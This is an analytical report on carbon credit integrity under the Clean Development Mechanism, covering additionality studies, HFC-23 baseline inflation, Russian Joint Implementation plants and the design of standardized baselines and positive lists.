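| Wind power | Low | 1,397 | Credits add little to income, and many governments support wind anyway |
| Switching between fossil fuels | Low | 232 | Credits have little effect on the choice of fuel |
| Waste heat recovery | Low | 222 | Savings on fuel are much larger than income from credits |
| Adipic acid plants | Medium | 257 | Likely additional, but production may move to plants that earn credits |
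| Coal mine methane | Medium | 170 | Likely additional, but at some risk of too many credits |
| Landfill gas | Medium | 163 | Likely additional, but at some risk of too many credits |
| Biomass power | Medium | 162 | Depends on local conditions |
| Nitric acid plants | High | 175 | Little reason to act without credits, and a strict baseline |

Hydropower and wind make up 87% of the credits with a low rating, so the headline result is mostly about these two technologies. The ratings also apply to types of project rather than individual projects. A wind farm in a poor country with expensive loans and no subsidies may well have needed the credits, and Cames and colleagues would have kept wind and small hydropower eligible in the least developed countries.

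Other organisations have stated the result more strongly. INFRAS, one of the institutes that carried out the study, says on its project page *Clean Development Mechanism* that about eight in ten projects would most probably have gone ahead anyway. But a low rating can also mean that a project was likely to overestimate its reductions. Efficient cookstoves rated low mainly because the assumptions about how much wood they saved were unrealistic, even though credits often failed to cover their costs.

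Carbon Market Watch (2017), a campaign group, warned that using the credits could raise emissions by over 3.5 billion tonnes. That is the whole potential supply of credits with a low rating, so emissions would rise that much only if all of them were used and none represented a real reduction. The figure is better read as an upper limit for these credits than as a forecast.

The ratings got worse over time, although many of the rules had improved. In 2007, Schneider considered additionality unlikely or questionable for roughly 40% of registered projects, which were expected to supply about 20% of credits. Projects with no income apart from credits made up about two-thirds of the portfolio then, but less than a quarter for 2013–2020, because developers had registered so many power projects in between. The Board had also simplified some tests, partly by listing technologies that automatically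 counted as additional.

### Measuring what projects achieved

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined studies that had compared projects with a control group or another credible reference. For each type of project they estimated the share of credits that represented real reductions:

achieved share = additionality × tonnes reduced ÷ credits issued.

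Additionality ranges from 0, for a project that would have happened anyway, to 1, for a fully additional project. If a project receives 100 credits and cuts emissions by 80 tonnes, its achieved share is 80% if its additionality is 1 and 0% if its additionality is 0.

In total, about 160 million of the 972 million credits they covered seem to have been real, or roughly 16%. Many people quote this figure as a verdict on carbon credits in general, but the studies come from several schemes and cover about a fifth of all the credits issued. (Joint Implementation, in the table, was the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in industrialised countries.)

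| Project type | Achieved share | Source of the projects studied |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 0% | CDM, in China |
| Improved forest management | 0% | California's offset programme |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Mostly voluntary schemes |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Joint Implementation, in Russia |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | A voluntary scheme |
| Destruction of HFC-23 | 68% | CDM and Joint Implementation |

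For the CDM, the review mainly adds evidence about wind power in China. The underlying study compared 1,494 CDM-supported wind projects with unsupported ones and found no statistically significant evidence that the supported projects were less financially viable. Probst and colleagues therefore set the achieved share at zero. This is a simplification, since failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. Still, that estimate agrees with the results from India and with the low rating that wind power received in 2016, and the three studies used different methods.

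The review also shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of baseline, even when the people choosing it have no financial interest in the credits. Two research groups evaluated the same 26 projects to prevent deforestation. One group's results imply that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the other's imply 18.5%. Both figures are far below what the developers claimed, so the developers clearly claimed too much, but a regulator trying to deduct the exact excess would not know which figure to use.

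No study of landfill gas, coal mine methane or nitric acid projects met the reviewers' criteria. Cames and colleagues thought these types were likely to be additional, so the average for the whole CDM could be higher than 16%. The true figure for the types in the review could also be lower, because most of the studies covered only some of the possible errors. The wind study, for example, assessed only additionality.

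### The cost of rejecting good projects

A stricter test would also have rejected projects that needed credits. Cames and colleagues argue that this mistake does less harm than accepting projects that didn't need them. Suppose a project would save 100 tonnes, but only goes ahead with credits. If the Board accepts it, the project saves 100 tonnes and the buyer of the credits emits 100 more. If the Board rejects it, nobody builds the project and the buyer has to cut 100 tonnes itself. Global emissions are the same either way, though rejection is probably more expensive. Accepting a project that would have gone ahead anyway raises emissions by 100 tonnes, because the buyer emits 100 more and the credits produce no extra savings.

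This argument holds as long as the buyer's limit is fixed. Governments might have agreed to weaker targets if they had expected credits to be scarce, in which case rejecting good projects would also have harmed the climate. If a donor pays for reductions without using them to emit more, funding a project that would have happened anyway only wastes money, while rejecting a good one loses a real reduction. A regulator can therefore use a more lenient test for such payments than for offsets.

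IETA (2017), an emissions trading industry association, replied to the 2016 study that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had steadily improved. CDC Climat Research's *10 lessons from 10 years of CDM* also points to continual reforms, including stricter baselines. Cames and colleagues accept many of the benefits, such as new technology and expertise in developing countries, but doubt that they make up for the unsound credits. Better rules for each type of project could not help much while the portfolio was shifting towards types that had little need for credits.

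There is also some evidence of reductions that nobody paid for. When credit prices collapsed, many projects stopped issuing credits. NewClimate Institute's *Impacts of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2015), which draws on a survey of 1,310 projects, describes some that kept their equipment running. If those projects were additional, they cut emissions without allowing anybody else to emit more. But a wind farm's continued operation without credits is weak evidence that it was additional, because a wind farm is cheap to run once built, whether or not it needed credits to get built.

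Landfill gas projects are a more informative case. An operator who only burns off the methane has good reason to stop when the payments end, unless the law requires the burning. Cames and colleagues recommended that buyers concentrate on existing projects at risk of stopping without payments, and buy from new projects only if they belong to the few highly rated types.

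## Baseline inflation in HFC-23 projects

A project can be additional and still earn too many credits if its baseline is too high. The best-documented example is factories that destroy the waste gas HFC-23. Cames and colleagues consider these projects likely to be additional, as long as no policy already promotes or requires the destruction. Before the CDM, manufacturers in developing countries released the gas into the air. The dispute is about how much of it they would have produced without the credits, because some seem to have produced more than necessary so that they could be paid to destroy it.

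By July 2015, 19 HFC-23 projects had received 540 million credits, about a third of the CDM's total, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016).

### Chemistry and money

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces roughly 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. Operators can lower this rate by adjusting the process, but not to zero, so they need an incinerator to destroy the rest.

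Under the Kyoto Protocol's rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on how much each gas warms the planet over a century. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a by-product rate of 3%, and destroys all its HFC-23, therefore earns

10,000 × 0.03 × 11,700 = 3.51 million credits.

This leaves out the small emissions from running the incinerator. The CDM's Methodologies Panel, a group of experts that advised the Executive Board, cited a best-practice rate of 1.4% in *Note on AM0001* (UNFCCC, 2010). UNFCCC is the United Nations climate convention, and AM0001 is the crediting method for HFC-23. At 1.4%, the same plant earns 1.64 million credits. Running wastefully earns it 1.87 million more for making the same amount of refrigerant.

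In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (2008), Wara calculated the value of such credits using prices of €10 per credit and €1.60 per kilogram of HCFC-22. At those prices, the plant with a 3% rate sells its refrigerant for €16 million and its credits for €35.1 million, and spends about €0.9 million on destroying the gas. If it lowered its rate to 1.4%, it would save some raw materials but lose €18.7 million a year in credits, more than it earns from the refrigerant.

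China taxed this credit revenue at 65%, which would leave the plant about €12 million. Even so, Wara calculated that making HCFC-22 purely for the credits would be profitable if they sold for more than €15 each. Credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

A plant can make high profits from credits without receiving too many of them. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while buyers of credits would probably pay €250–750 million. This is a very expensive way to destroy the gas, but it raises emissions only if the credits exceed the real reductions.

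### The safeguards and their weaknesses

The Board knew about the incentive to produce extra gas, so the crediting method in UNFCCC's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* restricted credits. A plant had to have operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, which prevented anyone from building a new one for the credits. The HCFC-22 output on which it earned credits could not exceed its highest annual output in the last three years of that period. The by-product rate used to calculate its credits could not exceed its lowest annual rate in those three years, or 3% if that was lower. Plants without enough data had to use 1.5%.

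Suppose a plant made 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2002, 2003 and 2004, and generated HFC-23 equal to 3.4%, 2.8% and 3.1% of that output. It could earn credits on up to 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at the 2.8% rate, which comes to 280 tonnes of HFC-23, or 3.28 million credits.

The main weakness was that these limits were only ceilings, and a plant below them earned credits for all the HFC-23 it destroyed. If the engineers in the example lowered the rate to 1.4%, the plant would destroy 140 tonnes and lose half its credits, so they had a strong reason to stay at 2.8%. A plant below its output ceiling also had a reason to make more HCFC-22, even if customers didn't want it.

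The baseline period also ended too late. According to Munnings and colleagues, the plan to credit HFC-23 destruction became public in 2003, but the baseline years ran until the end of 2004. Managers therefore had at least a year to raise their future ceiling by increasing output.

The 3% limit was a compromise. DuPont, a chemical company whose American plant had achieved 1.3%, urged the Board to use the best rate in the world. Project developers replied that their plants could not match it. The Board settled on a rough average of the rates reported in developing countries, at a time when, as Wara notes, it had data from only two plants. It had also received a warning in October 2004, when Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, said they were "highly concerned" about the method's consequences for the climate and the ozone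 layer. (HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, and governments were already phasing out its use as a refrigerant.)

### Suspicious figures from the baseline years

Wara looked for signs that plants had raised their baselines before crediting began. The plants' baseline by-product rates averaged 2.99%, just under the 3% maximum. Wara took this as a sign that the plants were at least less concerned about waste than manufacturers that could not earn credits. But the Board had based the maximum on typical rates in developing countries, so plants that reported honestly could also have averaged close to 3%.

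The output figures are more suspicious. Analysts had expected HCFC-22 production in developing countries to grow by 33% between 2002 and 2004, but at the participating plants it grew by 50%. Some of these plants could switch between HCFC-22 and other gases, so they could have raised output fairly easily.

Wara called the evidence circumstantial and said it was impossible to tell whether the plants were responding to demand or to the prospect of credits. Later figures make demand a plausible explanation for at least part of the growth. By 2009, more than half of the HCFC-22 made in developing countries came from production lines that could not earn credits, according to UNFCCC's *Approaches for AM0001* (2011).

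### What happened when credits stopped

Better evidence came from the plants' own monitoring reports. CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's formal request for stricter rules, drew on 163 of these reports. ThinkToSustain credits Lambert Schneider, who had also signed the 2004 warning, with evaluating the data.

By-product rates had varied a good deal between 2000 and 2004. Once crediting began, eleven plants ran at or just above the highest rate for which they could earn credits. So many plants are unlikely to have done this by chance. Another plant started below its limit but was above it in every later report.

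Two plants, one in Mexico and one in China, operated for a time without the incentive. Each reached its output ceiling before the end of a crediting year and kept operating, so it could earn no more credits that year, whatever its by-product rate. During these periods, both plants' by-product rates fell well below their limits. The Chinese plant, project 1105, had a lowest historical rate of 1.64%, but it averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009. Its rate was higher again when it could earn credits.

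This comparison is persuasive because it compares each plant with itself at different times. By-product rates also depend on how hard a plant is running and on the age of its catalyst, but project 1105 was producing a normal amount of HCFC-22 at the time. However, there were only two such plants.

A third plant, project 767, made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its ceiling. It then cut production or stopped, and resumed on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped when they reached the ceiling. This suggests that credits determined when the plants produced, though without them some might have made the same yearly amount on a different schedule.

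Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, concluded that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and that CDM rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Some of the claimed reductions may therefore not have been real. The plants destroyed nearly all of the extra HFC-23, so most of the harm came from the credits, which allowed buyers to emit more in exchange for the destruction of gas that would not otherwise have been made.

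### A stricter benchmark and a ban

Schneider proposed replacing the plants' own historical rates with an "ambitious" benchmark. CDM Watch requested one of 0.2%, far below any rate a plant had achieved. The plant with 10,000 tonnes of output would then earn at most 234,000 credits, minus a deduction for any HFC-23 it failed to destroy. Producing more HFC-23 would not earn it more credits. At $10 per credit, it would still receive up to $2.3 million a year, while running an existing incinerator would cost less than $0.4 million, so it would have good reason to keep destroying the gas.

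The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the existing method. The environmental campaign group EIA (2010) accused the Bank of dismissing the plant data. The Methodologies Panel was cautious, saying that plants might have produced less without the CDM and that the method ignored improvements in technology. The Board suspended the method in 2010 (CDM Watch, 2011).

In 2011 the panel recommended a rate of 1%, which would give the example plant 1.17 million credits. A plant could use 1.2% if it also destroyed enough HFC-23 from newer production lines that were not eligible for credits. The panel required these lines to exist already, because otherwise a company might build one just to qualify.

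Version 6 of the method adopted the 1% rate, according to Munnings and colleagues. Since no plant was known to have operated below 1.1%, plants could no longer earn extra credits by raising their rate. But the new rule applied to existing projects only when they renewed their crediting period. For the twelve projects that Munnings and colleagues studied, the first period ended between June 2013 and April 2016.

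By then the largest market had closed, because the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned HFC-23 credits from the European Union's emissions trading system from January 2013. IISD, a research institute, reports that the credits were banned because they gave plants an incentive to make extra HCFC-22, and that companies could use credits from existing projects until 30 April 2013. The ban stopped European companies from using doubtful credits to emit more, but it also removed the plants' main reason to run their incinerators. Munnings and colleagues warn that the plants could release gas equivalent to about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme.

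In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article of the same name, Calel (2011) doubted that a lower benchmark would solve the underlying problem. The comment describes a plant that is worth running only for the credits. Suppose it emits 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 1 tonne with one, and its owner would otherwise invest in something that emits nothing. The Board would prefer the plant not to run. Once it is running, however, issuing credits leads to 1 tonne of emissions and refusing them leads to 100. The owner expects the Board to issue the credits and therefore starts the plant, even if the Board knows the true baseline.

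The panel's condition about newer production lines addressed a small version of this problem. But Calel's model leaves out the buyer, who can use the 99 credits to emit 99 more tonnes, so refusing the credits does the climate no harm. The Board was also sometimes able to refuse credits, since it kept new plants out of the scheme even though they would probably release their HFC-23. Calel's alternative is to pay for the destruction directly through an international fund, which would avoid most of these difficulties but require governments to provide the money.

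### Russian plants without the safeguards

Joint Implementation, the CDM's counterpart for industrialised countries, is a second case. Host governments approved most of these projects themselves and issued 97% of the credits without international oversight. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes a study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss of four Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6 (sulphur hexafluoride) and had together received 54 million credits.

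Three of the four plants originally had safeguards against producing extra waste gas, and the fourth never had any. In 2011 these three dropped the safeguards from their project documents and then raised waste gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. At one plant, the by-product rate for SF6 rose from a historical 2% to 16.9%.

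An eightfold increase is hard to explain as normal variation. No increase on this scale occurred at the CDM plants, which mostly stayed close to their ceilings, so the CDM's safeguards seem to have prevented the worst abuse but did not remove the incentive.

Russia had little reason to object. Its industry had collapsed after the fall of the Soviet Union, so it could issue too many credits and still easily meet its Kyoto target. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) found in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions. Yeo reports that the researchers considered 97% of Germany's credits sound.

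### Did cautious rules make up for the inflation?

Munnings and colleagues argue that critics counted the credits that plants did not deserve but ignored the reductions for which plants received no credit. A plant's baseline stayed fixed for years, while its emissions without the CDM might have grown. Suppose the baseline is 100 tonnes a year and the plant destroys all its gas. It gets 20 credits too many in an early year when it would have emitted 80 tonnes, and 30 too few in a later year when it would have emitted 130. Most emitters would not make unpaid reductions, but destroying HFC-23 was so cheap that a plant could make them and still earn a large profit.

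They estimated both quantities for twelve projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013, using three forecasts of emissions without the CDM. The table gives the results, in tonnes of HFC-23, for the case they consider closest to the real CDM.

| Forecast of emissions without the CDM | Credits without a reduction | Reductions without a credit | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
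| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

They conclude that the net effect was probably close to zero. Even then, about 14% of the credits in the intermediate forecast did not correspond to a reduction. Their cases range from an increase of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to a decrease of 555 million. The first figure assumes that two of the plants would have emitted nothing without credits. The second describes an ideal CDM in which no plant inflated its baseline, so it is not an estimate of what happened.

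The study makes a good case that the plants' undeserved credits are only part of the account. The near-perfect balance is less convincing because it depends on a forecast, suggested by one industry expert, that each plant's HFC-23 would grow by about a quarter over five years and then level off. The low forecast assumes that plants would have installed incinerators without the CDM, although the researchers know of none in developing countries that did. The high forecast applies growth rates for the whole industry, including new factories, to existing plants.

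None of the three forecasts includes by-product rates as low as those the two plants achieved when they could earn no credits. Project 1105's rate fell from 1.64% to 1.1%, or by about a third. If all twelve plants had produced a third less HFC-23 than in the intermediate forecast, net over-crediting would be about 13,800 tonnes, or a third of the credits. This is only an illustration, since five months at one plant can't represent the whole group. But it shows how much the result depends on the by-product rate without credits, which nobody could observe at most of the plants.

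### Changed conduct and chosen assumptions

The HFC-23 plants could choose few assumptions because the crediting method fixed the formula and the inputs came from production records and flow meters. To earn more credits, a plant had to change how it operated, for example by running its process less efficiently.

In other projects, developers can raise the baseline just by changing their calculations. Suppose a developer protects 10,000 hectares of forest and forecasts that 200 hectares a year would otherwise disappear. If the forest loses 50 hectares in a year, the developer claims to have saved 150. But if similar unprotected forests lose only 70 hectares for every 10,000 that year, the project has probably saved 20. The developer may have based the forecast on a period or region with unusually high deforestation, or made an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

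West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, compared 26 forest projects in six countries with combinations of similar areas that had no project. They found that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the others had reduced it by much less than claimed.

Baseline inflation is easier to detect when it comes from changed conduct than when it comes from a developer's choice of assumptions. Changed conduct can leave traces in a plant's records, such as a by-product rate that falls when credits stop and rises when they resume. A forest project developer's assumptions leave no such trace in the forest, so an outsider has to construct a rival baseline, which is also an estimate. Even if the two baselines are far apart, the outsider can't tell from the gap whether the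 developer was dishonest or merely wrong.

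## Baselines set by regulators, from the Clean Development Mechanism to the Paris Agreement

Much of the trouble in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) arose because developers knew more about their projects than the regulator did and could use that knowledge to argue for generous baselines. A regulator can prevent such arguments by setting a standardized baseline, which is fixed in advance for a whole sector or region. But someone still has to choose that baseline, and developers can decide whether to take part.

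The CDM's detailed rules, which governments agreed in the 2001 Marrakech Accords, allowed a baseline equal to the average emissions of similar projects from the previous five years, counting only those in the top 20% for performance. Most crediting methods that used such benchmarks adopted the 20% threshold. *Towards a more standardised approach to baselines and additionality under the CDM* (Hayashi, Müller and colleagues, 2010), a report for the British government, says that nobody had made a detailed technical judgement about whether that threshold was the right one.

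### Why governments asked for common baselines

At the Cancún climate conference in December 2010, governments asked the CDM's Executive Board to develop standardized baselines. Setting a baseline for each project was slow and expensive. A developer had to collect data and pay for paperwork before knowing whether the Board would approve the project. These upfront costs could rule out small projects in poor countries. The project-by-project tests were also subjective. Governments hoped that standardized baselines would cut costs, make decisions more predictable and bring in countries and project types that the CDM had mostly missed. They gave priority to the least developed countries, small island states and countries with ten or fewer registered projects.

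The UNFCCC's *Standardized baselines under the clean development mechanism* (2010), a technical paper written for the conference, warned that a common test ignores most of the circumstances of individual projects. Such a test will therefore pass some projects that would have gone ahead anyway (false positives) and reject some that needed the credits (false negatives).

### How the 2011 guidelines worked

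Under the CDM Executive Board's *Guidelines for the Establishment of Sector Specific Standardized Baselines*, a government lists the technologies in a sector from the most to the least carbon-intensive, with the share of output that each produces. It then adds up the shares from the top of the list until they reach a set percentage, called the stringency level. The last technology needed to reach that level is the baseline. The Board adopted this general method in July 2011 and added the percentages in November.

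Cleaner technologies on a "positive list" automatically count as additional. To get on the list, a technology must cost more per unit of output than the dirtier ones that make up the set percentage, and it must not be required by any enforced law. The rules for fuels are almost the same, except that a barrier other than cost can also qualify them.

The stringency level is 80% for household energy, agriculture and power in isolated systems, such as a small island's grid, and 90% for everything else. The Board described both as interim values.

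Suppose a power system has the following mix. The emission rates are invented.

| Technology | Share of output | Running total | Tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Oil | 30% | 80% | 0.7 |
| Gas | 15% | 95% | 0.4 |
| Hydropower | 5% | 100% | 0 |

Coal and oil are enough to reach the 80% level, so oil is the baseline, and both gas and hydropower can go on the positive list if they cost more. (An example in the guidelines suggests that shares adding up to exactly the set percentage count as reaching it.) A new hydropower plant that generates 10,000 megawatt-hours a year earns 7,000 credits. Reaching the 90% level also requires gas, so gas becomes the baseline and only hydropower can go on the list. The same plant then earns 4,000 credits, which makes the higher percentage stricter.

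Small changes in the data can have large effects. If oil's share were 29% instead of 30%, and gas's share were one point higher, coal and oil together would reach only 79%. Gas would then be the baseline even at the 80% level, and the hydropower plant would lose 3,000 credits a year.

The rules for methane are simpler because they use the law as the baseline. If a country requires landfills to destroy 20% of their gas and enforces the rule, a landfill that destroys 60% can earn credits for the 40 percentage points above the requirement.

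### Cambodia's rice mills

Cambodia has about 27,000 rice mills. Most are small, and many run on second-hand diesel vehicle engines. They could instead run on gas made from waste rice husks, but a single mill would save too little carbon to justify its own CDM application. Cambodia's environment ministry and Japan's Institute for Global Environmental Strategies therefore proposed a baseline for the whole sector, which the Board approved in November 2013. It was the fourth standardized baseline in the world, according to the Cambodian Ministry of Environment's *The First Cambodian Standardized Baseline of Rice Mill Sector is Adopted* (2013).

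Diesel was easy to choose as the baseline technology because diesel-powered mills alone produced 90.9% of the rice in the survey, above the 90% level, according to slides by Uy (2014), an official at the ministry. The emission rate was harder to choose because diesel mills emitted from 0.022 to 0.090 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of rice. The next table shows the main options for the rate and what each would mean for two mills.

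| Way of setting the rate | Tonnes of CO2 per tonne of rice | Baseline for a mill making 800 tonnes of rice a year | Baseline for a mill making 2,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average (first proposal) | 0.054 | 43 | 108 |
| Average weighted by output | 0.048 | 38 | 96 |
| 90th percentile, which only the cleanest mills beat | 0.027 | 22 | 54 |
| Approved version: 80th percentile, separate for each size group | 0.0506 or 0.033 | 40 | 66 |

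A simple average gives a small, inefficient mill as much weight as a large one, so the result is high. The approved version is only slightly stricter than the first proposal for small mills, but it cuts the baseline for larger ones by almost 40%. This seems fair, since larger mills burn less diesel per tonne of rice. A single rate would have given small mills too few credits if it were strict, or large mills too many if it were lenient.

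The stricter figures came out of a long review. Cambodia made six submissions between December 2012 and May 2013, and UNFCCC's *Assessment Report for CDM proposed standardized baseline* (2013) lists 29 points that the UN climate secretariat raised. The original survey left out four provinces and included only one mill producing less than 100 tonnes a year. Few owners kept full records, so the surveyors extrapolated from a typical day's output and fuel use. The data covered one year instead of the required three. The Cambodian team surveyed more mills. It argued that the remaining gaps made the baseline stricter, because the sample contained too many large, efficient mills, and the secretariat accepted this argument.

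The approved text, UNFCCC's *Technology switch in the rice mill sector of Cambodia*, bases the rates on fuel use at 30 mills in each of the two size groups. It excludes mills that produce more than 3,000 tonnes a year, most of which already had equipment for making gas from husks. Excluding them was a sensible way to avoid paying for what large mills were already doing without help.

Husk-powered projects went on the positive list without anyone testing whether the smaller mills needed help, because a separate rule already treated small renewable energy projects in the least developed countries as additional. An early version of the proposal compared costs for a mill making 4,000 tonnes a year. Equipment for making gas from husks cost $74 per tonne of annual output, against $47 for diesel equipment, and saved only about $2 per tonne a year in running costs. If those figures are right, the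 extra investment would take more than 13 years to pay back, and few owners of such a mill would make it for the savings alone. But the secretariat could not trace some of the cost data, and the final version dropped the comparison.

The baseline reduced the paperwork. A mill had to monitor two quantities, the rice it produced and the diesel it burned, while the ordinary method required at least seven. But a mill making 800 tonnes would earn at most about 40 credits a year, worth about €400 at €10 each. Uy therefore expected mills to use the baseline mainly through "programmes of activities", a CDM arrangement that lets an organiser register many small projects together, and thought mill owners might still need special financial support.

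### Arbitrary percentages and old data

Critics doubted that the method would work as well in other sectors. In *Standardized Baselines for the CDM*, Schneider, Broekhoff and colleagues (2012) supported common baselines in principle but objected to using one method and the same percentages almost everywhere. They expected this to give some types of project too many credits and others too few. In November 2012, the CDM's own Methodologies Panel also recommended a thorough revision.

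One worry was that a baseline could be zero in a country still building fossil-fuel plants. Suppose a country gets 85% of its electricity from coal and 15% from hydropower. At the 90% level, coal's share falls short, so hydropower becomes the baseline. Because hydropower's emission rate is zero, no power project can earn credits. At the 80% level, coal is the baseline and a hydropower plant could earn the maximum credits. Nothing about the country's power plants justifies choosing one level over the other.

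Hayashi and Michaelowa (2013), in *Standardization of baseline and additionality determination under the CDM*, examined 14 existing CDM methods that used performance standards. They found that the right stringency level depended strongly on the sector and the technology. A single level for both the baseline and additionality was suitable only for new plants, not for improvements to old ones. For example, an upgrade that cut an old coal plant's emissions from 1.1 to 1.0 tonnes per megawatt-hour would earn no credits against a baseline based on gas plants, even though the reduction is real.

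They recommended narrower categories, by technology and region. These require more data, and a lack of data was already the main obstacle to using the existing methods. Companies may regard their fuel use as a trade secret, and in sectors such as cooking the data have to come from household surveys. A government can therefore set a crude baseline fairly soon, or a more precise one much later if it can pay for the surveys.

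The data also get old. The guidelines compared a new project with all the plants in a sector, including some built decades earlier, so coal could remain the baseline in a country that had not built a coal plant for ten years. Although the guidelines called for an update every three years, Schneider and colleagues understood that a registered project would keep its baseline until its crediting period ended. In their example, a government uses data from 2012 to set a baseline that is valid from 2015 to 2017. A developer registers a project in 2017, starts it in 2020 and earns credits for ten years, so the project's credits in 2029 are still based on data from 2012.

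### Governments that gain from a lax baseline

Companies and industry groups could draft a standardized baseline, but only the host country's government could submit it. That government had no Kyoto target, so it lost nothing directly from a lax baseline, and its industries received more foreign money. The regulator was supposed to correct the developers' bias, but it depended on proposals from governments with a similar bias.

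A government could benefit without falsifying anything, because it could decide how finely to divide a sector and the Board gave no guidance on the right level of detail. Suppose all the coal plants in the earlier example are in the north and everything else is in the south, with half the output in each region. For the country as a whole, the baseline at the 90% level is gas, at 0.4 tonnes. If the government splits the sector by region, the north's baseline becomes coal, at 1.0 tonnes, while the south's is still gas. A hydropower plant in the north then earns 10,000 credits instead of 4,000, and no project in the south loses any. The split would be reasonable if the two regions had separate grids, so a reviewer would have to know the country well to object.

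Governments could also calculate an electricity grid's emission rate with either the 2011 guidelines or an older tool. The tool's calculation is based on the plants recently added to the grid and the plants that reduce their output when a new one starts up. Cames and colleagues expected each country to pick whichever method gave the higher figure. They thought the older tool was more accurate because the guidelines took little account of how electricity systems work.

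Nearly all the standardized baselines approved by early 2016 were voluntary. The exception was an emission rate for the shared grid of southern Africa. Where the baseline was voluntary, a developer could also calculate one for its own project and use the higher of the two. Even if both methods were accurate on average, always choosing the higher result would produce too many credits.

Burundi's standardized baseline for cookstoves assumes that each person burns 1.5 tonnes of non-renewable wood a year in towns and 1.1 tonnes in the countryside. These figures are 24% and 33% higher than the 1.21 and 0.83 tonnes that a registered cookstove programme there had calculated using a more recent survey. That programme registered before the Board approved the standardized baseline, so it could not have benefited from the higher figures, but later programmes could.

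Schneider et al. and Cames et al. recommended that governments remain free to propose a baseline, but that every new project be required to use it once it was approved. This would stop developers, but not governments, from choosing between baselines. However, a project in unusual circumstances would be stuck with a baseline that didn't fit it. The UNFCCC paper of 2010 had suggested that voluntary use might be acceptable if the common baseline was strict enough, since developers would then give up some credits in return for less paperwork.

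These criticisms overlap partly because some of the same people wrote them. Michaelowa helped to write both the 2012 and the 2013 papers, and three of the 2012 authors also worked on the 2016 study. Most of the objections follow from the rules themselves, so readers can check them without relying on the authors' reputations. The critics could not measure how many unsound credits standardized baselines had produced, because there were so few projects to measure.

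### Positive lists

The CDM also had positive lists that did not depend on a country proposing a baseline. Projects qualified if they used a listed technology and met conditions such as a maximum size. By 2014 the main list for small projects covered technologies including solar power and offshore wind. A rule for larger power projects added any technology that made up less than 2% of a country's grid capacity, or less than 50 megawatts in total.

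Only 121 individually registered projects had used positive lists at the time of Cames and colleagues' study. The lists were much more common in programmes of activities, where about a third of the component projects used them. This was roughly what governments had wanted, since these programmes mostly served small and scattered users.

Rarity and high cost are easier to check than a developer's intentions, but they can be misleading. If solar power costs far more than coal power, income from credits may be too small to make up the difference, so anybody who still builds a solar plant is probably relying on a subsidy and would have built it without credits. Cames and colleagues counted 23 countries in which solar projects could qualify automatically even though the government already supported solar power. They suggested limiting automatic qualification to countries without such support and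 letting developers elsewhere make their case in the usual way.

They also pointed out that if the old tests remain available, a positive list can only increase the number of projects that qualify, because listed projects no longer have to pass the tests and other projects can still try. Adding a list therefore increases the number of false positives, unless the regulator also has a negative list of project types that can't qualify at all.

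Some lists had no expiry date at first, which was risky because the cost of solar power was falling quickly. In 2014 the Board introduced three-yearly reviews of the small-project list. To stay on it, a grid-connected renewable technology had to make up less than 3% of capacity on average worldwide or cost at least 50% more than fossil fuels. Cames and colleagues wanted similar reviews for the other lists.

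The Board later changed its rules for standardized baselines too. At its 100th meeting, it began to distinguish constant baselines from "dynamic" ones, which change while in force, according to Carbon Mechanisms' *EB 100 improves standardized baselines framework*. It also let countries choose a validity period longer than three years. Dynamic baselines address the problem of old data, but longer validity could worsen it for constant ones. UNFCCC's *Standardized baselines for A/R CDM Project Activities* (2019) records that the Board adopted a new standard on sector-specific baselines at its next meeting, more than seven years after it had set the interim percentages.

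### How an accurate average can give too many credits

Even an honest regulator with perfect data can award credits for carbon that would have stayed in the trees anyway. Suppose a region has five forests of equal size, which store 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, and none of the owners plans to cut down any trees. If the regulator correctly calculates the average, 100 tonnes, and offers owners a credit for every tonne above it, two of them earn credits for 20 and 40 tonnes per hectare without changing their plans.

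The owners of the two densest forests sign up and earn 20 and 40 credits per hectare, although their forests haven't changed. The other three have nothing to gain and stay out. If the scheme were compulsory and charged owners for every tonne below the average, the errors would be −40, −20, 0, +20 and +40, which add up to zero, but voluntary participation leaves only the positive ones.

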